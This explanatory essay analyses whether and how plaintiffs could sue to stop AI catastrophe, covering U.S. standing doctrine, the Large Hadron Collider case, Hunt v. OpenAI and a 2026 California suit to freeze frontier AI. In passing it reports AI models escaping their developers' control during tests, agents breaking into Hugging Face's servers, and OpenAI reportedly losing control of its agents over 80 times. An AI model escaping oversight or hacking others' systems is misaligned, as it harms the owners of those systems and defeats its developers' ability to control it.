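But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court explained that sharing an injury with many others does not by itself prevent someone from suing. A group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have required the organisation to disclose its donors. Millions of other voters lacked the same information, but the Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had standing because the law entitled them to that information and they could have used it when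 voting. The Court distinguished abstract harms, such as dismay that someone is breaking the law, from concrete but widespread harms, such as injuries from a mass tort, in which one wrong injures many people.

On that reasoning, an AI catastrophe should count as a concrete harm, since each person's death is a concrete injury even if everyone else dies too. Erosion of trust in elections by AI looks more like an abstract harm, although a voter might succeed if a statute entitled her to specific information about an AI system.

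*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) relaxed the requirements further for a state. Massachusetts wanted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court ruled 5–4 that the state had standing because rising seas were already covering its coastal land. The majority wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that regulating cars would reduce the risk to some extent even if other countries kept polluting.

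The decision is less useful to someone worried about AI than that sentence suggests. Massachusetts had already lost land, so its case did not rest on the remote risk alone. The majority also said that states deserve "special solicitude", which private claimants do not get. Congress had expressly authorised challenges to the agency's decisions, and the Court has held that someone using a procedural right of this kind to protect a concrete interest need not meet all the normal standards for showing that the harm is immediate and that a court could redress it. No federal statute gives the public a comparable right to challenge the training of a frontier model, although Congress could create one.

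### Expected victims and likely victims

When many people each face a small risk, courts sometimes consider statistical estimates of the harm. The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An international treaty had banned it with some exemptions, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much. The group's expert predicted that the exemptions for 2005 would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

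The court first dismissed the case because the risk to an individual in any one year was trivial. It changed its mind after the EPA's own expert explained that a lifetime was the more appropriate period. Over a lifetime, the exemptions gave each person a chance of non-fatal skin cancer of 1 in 200,000 according to the pesticide industry, or 1 in 129,000 according to the EPA. The judges inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would get cancer, and held that this was enough for standing. (The group then lost on the merits.)

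With 500,000 members and a risk of 1 in 200,000, the expected number of victims is 500,000 ÷ 200,000, or 2.5. If *p* is each member's risk, *n* is the number of members, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one member is harmed is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This comes to 92 per cent. On the EPA's figure, the expected number is 3.9 and the chance is 98 per cent.

If the same group sued over a project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the members' risks would no longer be independent, because either all of them would die or none would.

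| | Pesticide exemption | 1% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 5,000 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | 92% | 1% |

The second project is 2,000 times as dangerous to each member as the pesticide and has 2,000 times as many expected victims, who would die rather than get a treatable cancer. But if the court asks whether any member is likely to be harmed, the group has standing to challenge the pesticide and not the project that might kill everyone. Doubling the group's membership would not help, because it would raise the chance that the pesticide harms at least one member to 99 per cent but leave the chance that the second project harms anyone at 1 per cent.

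The D.C. Circuit did not say which of the three rows in the table matters most. Its requirement of a "substantial probability" of injury suggests that the last row does, but in *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), a case about forest fires, it held that a smaller increase in risk is enough when the injury is more drastic. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit similarly held that the necessary probability depends on how severe the harm would be, and allowed a man to sue over the risk of catching a fatal disease from beef. Other courts are stricter. In *Shain v. Veneman* (2004), the Eighth Circuit did not let landowners sue over their fear that a sewage lagoon on a floodplain would make a rare flood worse.

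The D.C. Circuit soon became more cautious about small risks. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, challenged a safety standard for tyre-pressure warnings in cars as too weak. The D.C. Circuit (2007) said that the group had to show both that the standard substantially increased the risk to its members and that their total risk, including that increase, was substantial. The D.C. Circuit (2008) found that the group's statistics did not show this and dismissed the case. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an organisation with 700,000 members must have some who would visit the forests at issue, and required the organisation to name a member who would be harmed.

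*Summers* casts doubt on the D.C. Circuit's inference from the size of NRDC's membership, but it would not block a case about human extinction, since a plaintiff group could name any of its members as someone at risk. The requirement of a substantial total risk would be harder to meet. A judge who took severity into account could find a 1 per cent chance of death substantial, as few people would board an aeroplane with that risk.

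The group would then have to prove the 1 per cent figure. In the pesticide case, both sides relied on the same quantitative model, which the EPA's expert had built. Nobody has a comparable model of AI catastrophe. Expert surveys are some evidence, but a judge may be reluctant to treat an average of informed guesses as a measured risk.

### The case against the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for a lawsuit to prevent human extinction is a case about the Large Hadron Collider, an underground machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in federal court in Hawaii to stop the collider. They feared that the collisions might produce a microscopic black hole or an exotic kind of matter that would consume the Earth. The defendants included the US Department of Energy and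 CERN, the European organisation that built the collider. The plaintiffs mainly argued that the federal agencies had not prepared the environmental assessment that American law requires for major federal actions.

The government replied that any injury was not personal to Sancho, because the collider would have to destroy the whole world to affect him. As Ashley Tan of the *Michigan Telecommunications and Technology Law Review* explains, it also argued that CERN was responsible for the machine, and that the plaintiffs had sued too late because any duty of oversight arose in 1997 or 1998, when the United States committed to the project. If a court accepted all these arguments, nobody could ever have sued. In 1998 the danger would have looked even more speculative than it did ten years later.

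In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the claims against the federal agencies on 26 September, sixteen days after protons first travelled round the collider. She ruled that the collider was not a major federal action, because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the construction costs and had no control over how CERN ran it. The court therefore had no jurisdiction under the environmental statute, and it did not decide whether the collider was safe. Gillmor accepted that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but did not think Congress had passed the statute so that people could hold that debate in a federal court.

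Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, including two Nobel prize winners, had meanwhile entered the case to explain why they considered the collider safe. Their main reason was that cosmic rays have been causing collisions at least as energetic on Earth for billions of years. The Atlantic Legal Foundation's *Amicus Brief Summary* (2009) shows that their lawyers also argued that the plaintiffs had no particularised injury and that the project would go ahead even if the United States withdrew its money.

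The Ninth Circuit's short ruling in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) upheld the dismissal, but for lack of standing. A claimant who complains that the government skipped a procedure must still show an injury in fact, which in the Ninth Circuit requires at least a "credible threat of harm". Wagner had alleged only that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences", and the judges held that a speculative fear is not an injury. They added that even if it were, he could not show that the government's failure to write an assessment would cause the destruction of the Earth, because the government did not control CERN. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* notes that the collider was by then running at half its full energy.

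A claimant suing an American AI company would avoid several of Wagner's problems. The company controls its own models and is subject to the jurisdiction of American courts. Its chief executive may have warned of the danger, whereas CERN's physicists insisted that there was none. The physicists could also cite billions of years of natural cosmic-ray collisions as evidence of safety, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The claimant would still have to show a credible threat of harm, as the Ninth Circuit requires, but could use safety tests and the incidents of 2026 as evidence.

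Judges will find it difficult to decide whether a threat is credible when almost all the experts work in the field they are being asked to restrain. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that judges who cannot assess the physics can still assess the people vouching for it, for example by asking what they stand to gain and how often they have revised their theories. This approach would give considerable weight to warnings from an AI developer's own staff, because most of them profit from building the technology.

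### Three lawsuits against OpenAI

Sixteen people, identified only by their initials, filed a class action against OpenAI and Microsoft in California in June 2023. The Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), known as *P.M. v. OpenAI*, begins with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation. It cites a survey in which half of AI experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. But most of its 15 legal claims are about the companies' alleged taking of personal data from the internet.

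The plaintiffs wanted a temporary freeze on commercial access to the products and on their commercial development until the companies satisfied the court that they had met some or all of a list of demands. The demands included an independent "AI Council" to approve each use of the products in advance, and technical measures to prevent the technology from surpassing human intelligence and harming others. The plaintiffs also wanted a fund, financed by a share of the companies' revenue, to pay "data dividends" to everyone whose data the companies had taken.

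Even if losing control of one's data is an injury, a freeze on superhuman AI would prevent a different one. The Supreme Court repeated in *TransUnion* that a claimant needs standing for each remedy she seeks. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police officers had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages but could not get an injunction against chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Similarly, the *P.M.* plaintiffs might have obtained an order about the use of their data without having standing to ask for the freeze. No court ruled on the point, because the plaintiffs dropped the case less than three months later, according to Law360's *P.M. et al v. OpenAI LP et al* (2023).

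A similar suit by software engineers, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, did reach a judge, Vince Chhabria, who dismissed the 204-page complaint in a two-page ruling in May 2024. Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, reports that Chhabria found the complaint full of "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that made it nearly impossible to assess the legal claims. Chhabria agreed that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He let them file a shorter complaint and did not decide whether a risk to humanity could ever give someone standing.

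Judge Jill Otake of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii came closer to deciding this question in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate who represented himself, wanted to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted comprehensive safety measures. Unlike the earlier plaintiffs, he did not rely on his personal data. He sued under state law for public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public) and defective products, among other claims. MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) quotes the company's reply that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product.

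Otake ruled in September 2025 that Hunt lacked standing, first because he had not shown an injury in fact. She emphasized the tentative words in his complaint, which said that jobs "could" disappear, AI "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, and tourism faced "potential" disruption. None of these harms was certainly impending. Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake, and he had not shown that the risks would affect him differently from other residents of Hawaii.

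Her conclusion about these allegations seems right, but two of her reasons are broader than they needed to be. She applied the "certainly impending" test without considering whether there was a substantial risk. She also reasoned as if claimants must always be affected differently from their neighbours, which *Akins* does not require. Under that rule, nobody could sue a company that was about to poison a city's water supply. A complaint about a specific model, with test results showing what it could do, would give a court more to decide.

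Otake allowed Hunt to amend his complaint, and Hunt did so in October 2025, with a new request for an injunction. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025), OpenAI answered that the harms were still only possible and that an order against one company would not prevent them.

### What an injunction requires besides standing

A claimant with standing must still meet four conditions to get a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case is pending. She must show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours her, and that the order would be in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out these conditions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmentalists wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training to protect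 whales. The Court rejected the Ninth Circuit's view that a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough in a strong case, and found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the danger to the whales. AI companies that supply the military could make a similar argument about national security.

Extinction is the clearest possible case of irreparable harm, but under *Winter* it also has to be likely, and a 1 per cent chance is not. The judge and economist Richard Posner had proposed a different approach in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). He would grant a preliminary injunction if

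*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the harm if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and *H*_d is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it.

Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction before the trial ends. At $10 million a life for 8 billion people, the expected loss is $80 billion. If the plaintiff has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the judge multiplies that loss by 0.1 to get $8 billion. If delay would cost the developer $5 billion, the judge multiplies that cost by 0.9, the chance that the plaintiff loses, to get $4.5 billion. The first figure is larger, so the judge should stop the run. This calculation includes harm to people other than the plaintiff, which a court could consider as part of the public interest.

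Posner's formula avoids the odd result that a likely small harm justifies an injunction and an unlikely enormous one does not. But when the possible harm is this large, the formula could justify stopping almost anything that someone had a plausible legal claim against. Even at a one-in-a-billion chance that the collider would destroy the Earth, the expected loss would have been $80 million, and a judge has no reliable way to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion. Requiring that harm be likely protects defendants from such claims, but it also excludes some small but real risks.

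Under the federal rules, a claimant who obtains a preliminary injunction must also normally provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges sometimes ask public-interest groups for only a nominal amount, but they might hesitate to do so if a delay would cost a developer billions. A final injunction does not require security, but the claimant must win the case first, and the training run might be over by then.

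Judges also prefer narrow orders. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers had standing because genetically engineered alfalfa posed a substantial risk of contaminating their crops. The Supreme Court nevertheless overturned a nationwide ban on planting it, partly because the government might have allowed limited planting that posed little danger to the farmers. A claimant who asked a court to keep a model off the internet during testing would therefore be more likely to succeed than one who asked it to stop all development.

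A court order is not too broad merely because it protects everyone. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) restricted federal judges' power to issue injunctions for people who are not parties to the case, but the Supreme Court accepted that an order protecting the plaintiff may also benefit others. It gave the example of a person who sues a neighbour over loud music, where an order to turn the music down helps the whole street. An order to prevent human extinction would similarly benefit everyone, because a court cannot protect the plaintiff alone from extinction.

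### Restraining one developer among several

Otake also held that Hunt had not explained how an order against OpenAI would solve the problems he described, especially when its competitors could continue to operate in Hawaii. Hunt's proposed order was also weak because it applied only in Hawaii. If a terrorist in California used ChatGPT to help make a virus, the resulting epidemic could still reach Honolulu.

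Whether stopping one developer reduces the total risk depends on how the risk arises. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If a court stops one developer and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. The order removes about a fifth of the risk, roughly the share that this developer created.

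Misuse is different because a terrorist needs only one model. If five chatbots would help him equally and a court withdraws one, he can use another, and the danger stays the same. An injunction could even increase the danger if the company's customers moved to less careful competitors. Hunt's complaints about job losses and misinformation had the same weakness as a misuse claim, because other companies' products could cause those harms too. Asking OpenAI to prevent its own models from escaping during tests, as they did in July 2026, would have given him a better argument.

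Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to show that a partial remedy is enough. Otake answered that Congress had authorised the challenge in that case. That authorisation made Massachusetts's task easier, but the Supreme Court had already held in *Larson v. Valente* (1982), a case about religious charities, that a remedy need not cure every injury. A claimant who could show that an order would remove a fifth of a serious risk would have a respectable argument even without a statute authorising the challenge.

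The Supreme Court has considered a similar question about climate change without settling it. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and land trusts asked a court to limit emissions from five power companies, which together produced about a tenth of US carbon dioxide emissions and a far smaller share of the world's. The justices split four to four on standing, which left in place a lower court's ruling that the plaintiffs could sue. They then rejected the federal nuisance claim because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating emissions.

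A claimant can answer part of the objection by suing several developers at once. In November 2026, advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under California law, and Article III does not bind state courts. An order against all five companies would still not cover developers in other countries or anyone who has already downloaded an open model.

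## The 2026 California lawsuit to halt frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen (which lost the tyre-pressure case), Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which covers almost any illegal business practice, whether or not it harms a competitor.

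Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
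- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

### A ceiling on capability

The nonprofits are asking for two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best ones on the day of filing. The other would forbid them to let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

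The capability ceiling does not fit the evidence very well. Every incident the nonprofits can cite involved a model that existed before 12 November, and the ceiling would let the companies keep using those models. Yet it might block a new model whose only improvement was better translation. If each company has its own ceiling, a company that was behind its competitors in November would have to stay behind. The nonprofits could reply that nobody can reliably predict which dangerous abilities a larger model will acquire, so a court has to set the limit before training starts.

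The ban on autonomous research addresses a more specific fear, that AI will improve itself until people can't control or understand it. A judge would have to decide what counts as autonomous. An engineer who asks a model to test her idea is directing the research, but if she approves 500 of the model's own experiments a day without reading them, the model is arguably directing it.

### The companies' warnings as evidence

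Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the defendants. In the complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

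Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. But California makes an exception for a party's own statements, including those of people authorised to speak for a company. The warnings may also help to prove knowledge of the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

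Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than they look. The nonprofits quote Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Tamlyn Hunt, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii, quotes him more fully in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. In that version Altman says "sort of lead", and Hunt concedes that Altman was probably joking. Altman was also not speaking for OpenAI, which he and others founded six months later. Amodei's 25 per cent figure is about AI in general and does not show how much risk any one company's next model would add.

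The most useful statement may be a passage the complaint cites from the registration statement for Anthropic's share offering, which the company amended two days before the suit. The passage warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. A company can be liable to investors if its registration statement misleads them, so its lawyers check it carefully. But this also gives the company a reason to mention every risk it can think of.

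Using warnings in this way could discourage companies from giving them. California courts do not allow a plaintiff to prove negligence by showing that the defendant repaired a hazard after an accident, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. No similar rule protects an executive who describes a danger in advance.

### Why the nonprofits chose a state court

In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), the US Supreme Court confirmed that state courts do not have to apply the federal standing test, even when they decide questions of federal law. The nonprofits therefore do not need to show that a catastrophe is imminent or that it threatens them personally, unless California law requires it.

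The companies could try to move the case to federal court, a step called removal. Defendants can usually remove a suit based on state law only if the parties come from different states and no defendant is at home in the state where the plaintiff sued. Several of these companies have their headquarters in California, so they might argue instead that the case raises a federal question, for example if the nonprofits rely on the federal hacking law.

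Even if this argument worked, it might not help them much. A defendant that removes a case to federal court has to show that the court has jurisdiction, which includes showing that the plaintiff has federal standing. If the plaintiff lacks standing, the judge must send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. A company that removed the case and then convinced the judge that nobody has standing to sue over AI catastrophe would end up back in state court in San Francisco.

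### Staff time as lost money

Before 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the public without having lost anything. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. Californians then voted for Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the practice. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks labelled as made in the United States, the California Supreme Court held that the loss can be very small but must be economic. Even a great risk of death therefore does not qualify, though losing a few days' wages might.

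To sue under the UCL, an organisation must have lost something itself. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Amalgamated Transit Union v. Superior Court* (2009) that it cannot rely on its members' losses. This differs from federal court, where the NRDC relied on its members' risk of cancer.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) made that much easier. Aetna, a health insurer, had allegedly threatened doctors who referred patients to providers outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours on the problem, including advising doctors. The California Supreme Court held unanimously that this time could count as lost money or property, because the association was paying for it and could have used it for something else. The court set two main limits. The organisation must be responding to a threat to its genuine, existing mission, and time spent on the lawsuit or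 preparing for it does not count.

At $50 an hour, 200 hours of work would cost a nonprofit $10,000. That loss would entitle it to seek an injunction protecting the general public, which the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) is available to a plaintiff who satisfies Proposition 64. The plaintiffs in *P.M. v. OpenAI* would not have had this advantage in federal court.

The US Supreme Court took a much stricter view of diverted resources in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Medical groups opposed to abortion had challenged the rules for an abortion drug, and claimed standing partly because they had spent money on studies, petitions and public education. The Court held unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against what the defendant has done. It had allowed a fair-housing group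 to sue in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), but in that case a property company had lied to the group's employee about which flats were available, which directly interfered with the group's advice to tenants.

That decision does not bind California's courts, but the companies may be able to use it. Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law, and its preamble refers to the standing requirements of the US Constitution, so the companies can argue that California should follow the federal courts now that those courts have become stricter. A trial judge has to apply *Aetna* regardless, so only the California Supreme Court could accept the argument.

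The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from each company's models, ABC News reports. Heat Initiative works on children's safety online, so it could point to any campaign it dropped. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to deal with risks from AI, so the companies can say that spending money on those risks is its job. The case can continue even if only one of the four qualifies to sue, but each company may also insist that the nonprofits trace a loss to its own conduct. The attacks and intrusions in the complaint's opening paragraph involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the other three companies could argue that the nonprofits' losses can't be traced to them.

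### Finding a law that the companies have broken

The "unlawful" limb of the UCL treats a breach of another law, whether federal, state or local, as unfair competition. That other law need not give private parties a right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private organisation sue shops for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning such sales gave it no right to sue. Since Proposition 64, such a plaintiff would also need to have suffered a loss.

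Hacking is the easiest of the five practices to connect to a law, since state and federal statutes forbid unauthorised access to computers. The nonprofits would still have to prove every element of the statute they rely on, including intent, and courts have not yet settled how intent applies to AI agents. They also accuse the companies of "deploying" systems that hack, but the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental ones OpenAI was testing.

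No statute prohibits companies from building artificial general intelligence or letting AI improve itself, so the nonprofits rely on a broader rule, public nuisance, to challenge these practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they base this claim on past incidents and possible future harm.

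*Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the complaint also describes the companies' practices as "unfair". A practice can be unfair without breaking another law, but California's appeal courts disagree about the test for unfairness. Some weigh the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the practice, which would let a judge consider catastrophic risk directly. Others require the practice to go against a policy that legislators have already adopted.

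### Who may sue over a public nuisance

In California a nuisance can be anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is a public nuisance when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A defendant therefore cannot object that the harm is too widespread.

But under section 3493 of the Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to her. Courts have generally taken this to mean that her injury must differ in kind, not just in severity, from everyone else's. If a company illegally blocks a road, a driver who crashes into the barrier can sue, but drivers who have to take a detour cannot. In *Venuto v. Owens-Corning* (1971), a California appeal court held that people who lived near a fibreglass factory could not sue for public nuisance over air pollution because the rest of the community suffered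 the same kind of harm.

A claim based on human extinction would fail this test because everyone would suffer the same injury. An organisation whose servers an AI agent had broken into would probably pass it. Hugging Face may therefore have a better nuisance claim than the nonprofits, although it does not want to sue.

The nonprofits can argue that section 3493 does not apply because they are suing under the UCL and rely on nuisance only as the law that the companies have broken. If they may borrow a criminal statute that gives them no right to sue, they can argue that they may also borrow nuisance law, with their lost money taking the place of a special injury. The companies can answer with *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court said that plaintiffs may not use the UCL to get around a law that bars the claim. The court has since distinguished such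 a bar from the mere absence of a right to sue, and section 3493 could be either. Its words "but not otherwise" sound like a bar, but they restrict nuisance claims and do not mention unfair competition. If the judge treats them as a bar, the nonprofits will lose most of their case, though not the part about hacking.

They could also argue that their spending is a special injury, because the general public has not had to pay for campaigns about AI. A judge would probably be wary of this argument, since any organisation could then get around the rule by campaigning against the nuisance.

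On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He too relies on the UCL and public nuisance, but unlike a private plaintiff, he need not have lost money or suffered a special injury. His suit is also narrower, because it challenges how OpenAI tests and monitors its models and does not treat building more capable ones as unlawful in itself.

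### What the companies are likely to argue

Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), published on 18 November, mentions neither. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint. Any account of the companies' defence is therefore a prediction based on the law and on their arguments in other cases.

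The companies will probably begin with a demurrer, in which they argue that the nonprofits would have no claim even if everything they alleged were true. At that stage the judge has to assume that the nonprofits' factual allegations are true, including the allegation that the companies have no reliable way to control their models.

**Speculative harm.** OpenAI told the court in Hawaii that the harms Hunt feared were only possible, and the five companies can argue the same about human extinction. The UCL allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits need not wait for a disaster, but they must show a real threat. They have a good deal of evidence on loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents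 more than 80 times during testing. The nonprofits would need a much longer argument to show that such losses of control threaten human extinction.

Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have shown real safety problems but will find it considerably harder to justify a freeze. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, and points out that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either. The comparison partly helps the nonprofits, because regulators have to approve a new airliner or medicine before a company can sell it.

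California's rule on preliminary injunctions is also more favourable to the nonprofits than the federal one. Judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other. This test resembles Posner's formula more than the Supreme Court's test in *Winter*, and would give a judge more room to act on a small chance of an enormous loss. The judge would still have to find some real prospect that the nonprofits will win.

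AI companies already use the First Amendment's protection of speech to challenge regulation. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes SpaceXAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A ban on new models raises a different question because it would stop companies from producing something rather than require them to disclose information. Companies could cite *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper as a public nuisance.

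The nonprofits can reply that they object to what the models do, such as breaking into computers, not to ideas they express. That is a good answer to the claim about hacking, but a less convincing defence of the capability ceiling, which would also apply to a model that only wrote better prose. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), about protests outside an abortion clinic, the Supreme Court held that an injunction must not restrict more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest.

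**Several independent developers.** Besides pointing to foreign competitors, the companies can say their own engineers might leave to start a firm the order would not cover. They can also say each defendant deserves its own trial. Meta, for example, could argue that an intrusion by one of OpenAI's agents is no reason to stop Meta from training a model. The nonprofits' best reply is that all five companies are pursuing the same goal and none has shown it can control the result, but this again makes their case depend more on future harm than on the incidents.

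The companies can argue that halting AI development is a matter for legislatures. California judges can refuse a remedy under the UCL if it would draw them into complicated policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court agreed that a judge should not calculate and supervise nursing home staffing levels when a state agency could do it. Deciding whether one model is more capable than another would be at least as difficult. The companies can add that California already has a statute on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which relies mainly on disclosure and which only the Attorney General can enforce.

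This is probably the companies' best argument against the freeze, but it has weaknesses. No agency has the power to approve or reject a frontier model, so if a judge leaves the matter to regulators, nobody may decide it. *Cel-Tech* also distinguishes failing to forbid something from permitting it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence in September, but according to EconoTimes it has no mandatory timeline and no sanctions.

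### Rulings that would matter elsewhere

A decision by a Superior Court judge binds only the parties, so its wider effect would depend on an appeal. If an appeal court published a decision holding that staff time diverted to AI risk counts as lost money, trial courts across California would have to follow it. Any established nonprofit with a relevant mission could then sue a developer there without finding a victim. But if the California Supreme Court narrowed *Aetna* to match *Hippocratic Medicine*, environmental and consumer groups could no longer sue on the basis of diverted staff time, even in cases unrelated to AI.

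The nonprofits could also win an order narrower than a freeze. The UCL lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the unlawful practice, so she could, for instance, forbid the companies to test models with hacking abilities on computers that can reach the internet. Such an order would relate directly to incidents that have already happened. It would also be easier to enforce than a freeze, since an inspector can check a network connection much more easily than measure general capability.

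Surviving the demurrer would by itself help the nonprofits, because they could then demand internal documents about safety tests and incidents from all five companies. The companies would probably resist. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

The companies could seek US Supreme Court review of a final state court ruling more easily than the nonprofits could. In *ASARCO*, the Court held that a defendant who loses in state court may ask it to review a federal question even if the plaintiff never had federal standing, because the judgment itself injures the defendant. The companies could therefore ask the Court to review their free speech argument if the nonprofits won a freeze. If the nonprofits lost on that argument, they would first have to meet the federal standing test, which they had sued in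 state court to avoid.

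## Claims by associations under European and human rights law

The nonprofits in California have to show that they lost money because of the AI companies' conduct. In Europe, an association can often sue without any loss of its own and without an injured member in court, because legislators have authorised certain organisations to act for other people. Lawyers call such a case a representative action. Three laws that allow it could apply to AI:

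| Law | Who may sue | What the organisation must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 80 | A non-profit with public-interest aims that works on data protection; it needs people's authorisation unless national law waives this | A use of personal data that breaches the GDPR and may affect the rights of identifiable people | An end to the breach; compensation only for people who authorised the claim |
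| EU Representative Actions Directive | An organisation that a member state has approved as a "qualified entity" | A business's breach of a listed EU law that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests | An injunction, including an interim one; refunds, repairs or compensation |
| Dutch Civil Code, Article 3:305a | A foundation or association whose articles cover the interests at stake and which represents the people concerned well enough | An unlawful act that affects similar interests of many people | Declarations and injunctions; since 2020, damages in some cases |

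Under all three, the organisation must still identify a legal duty the defendant has breached. Organisations can also bring claims under human rights law, but mainly against governments.

### Thirteen years over free games

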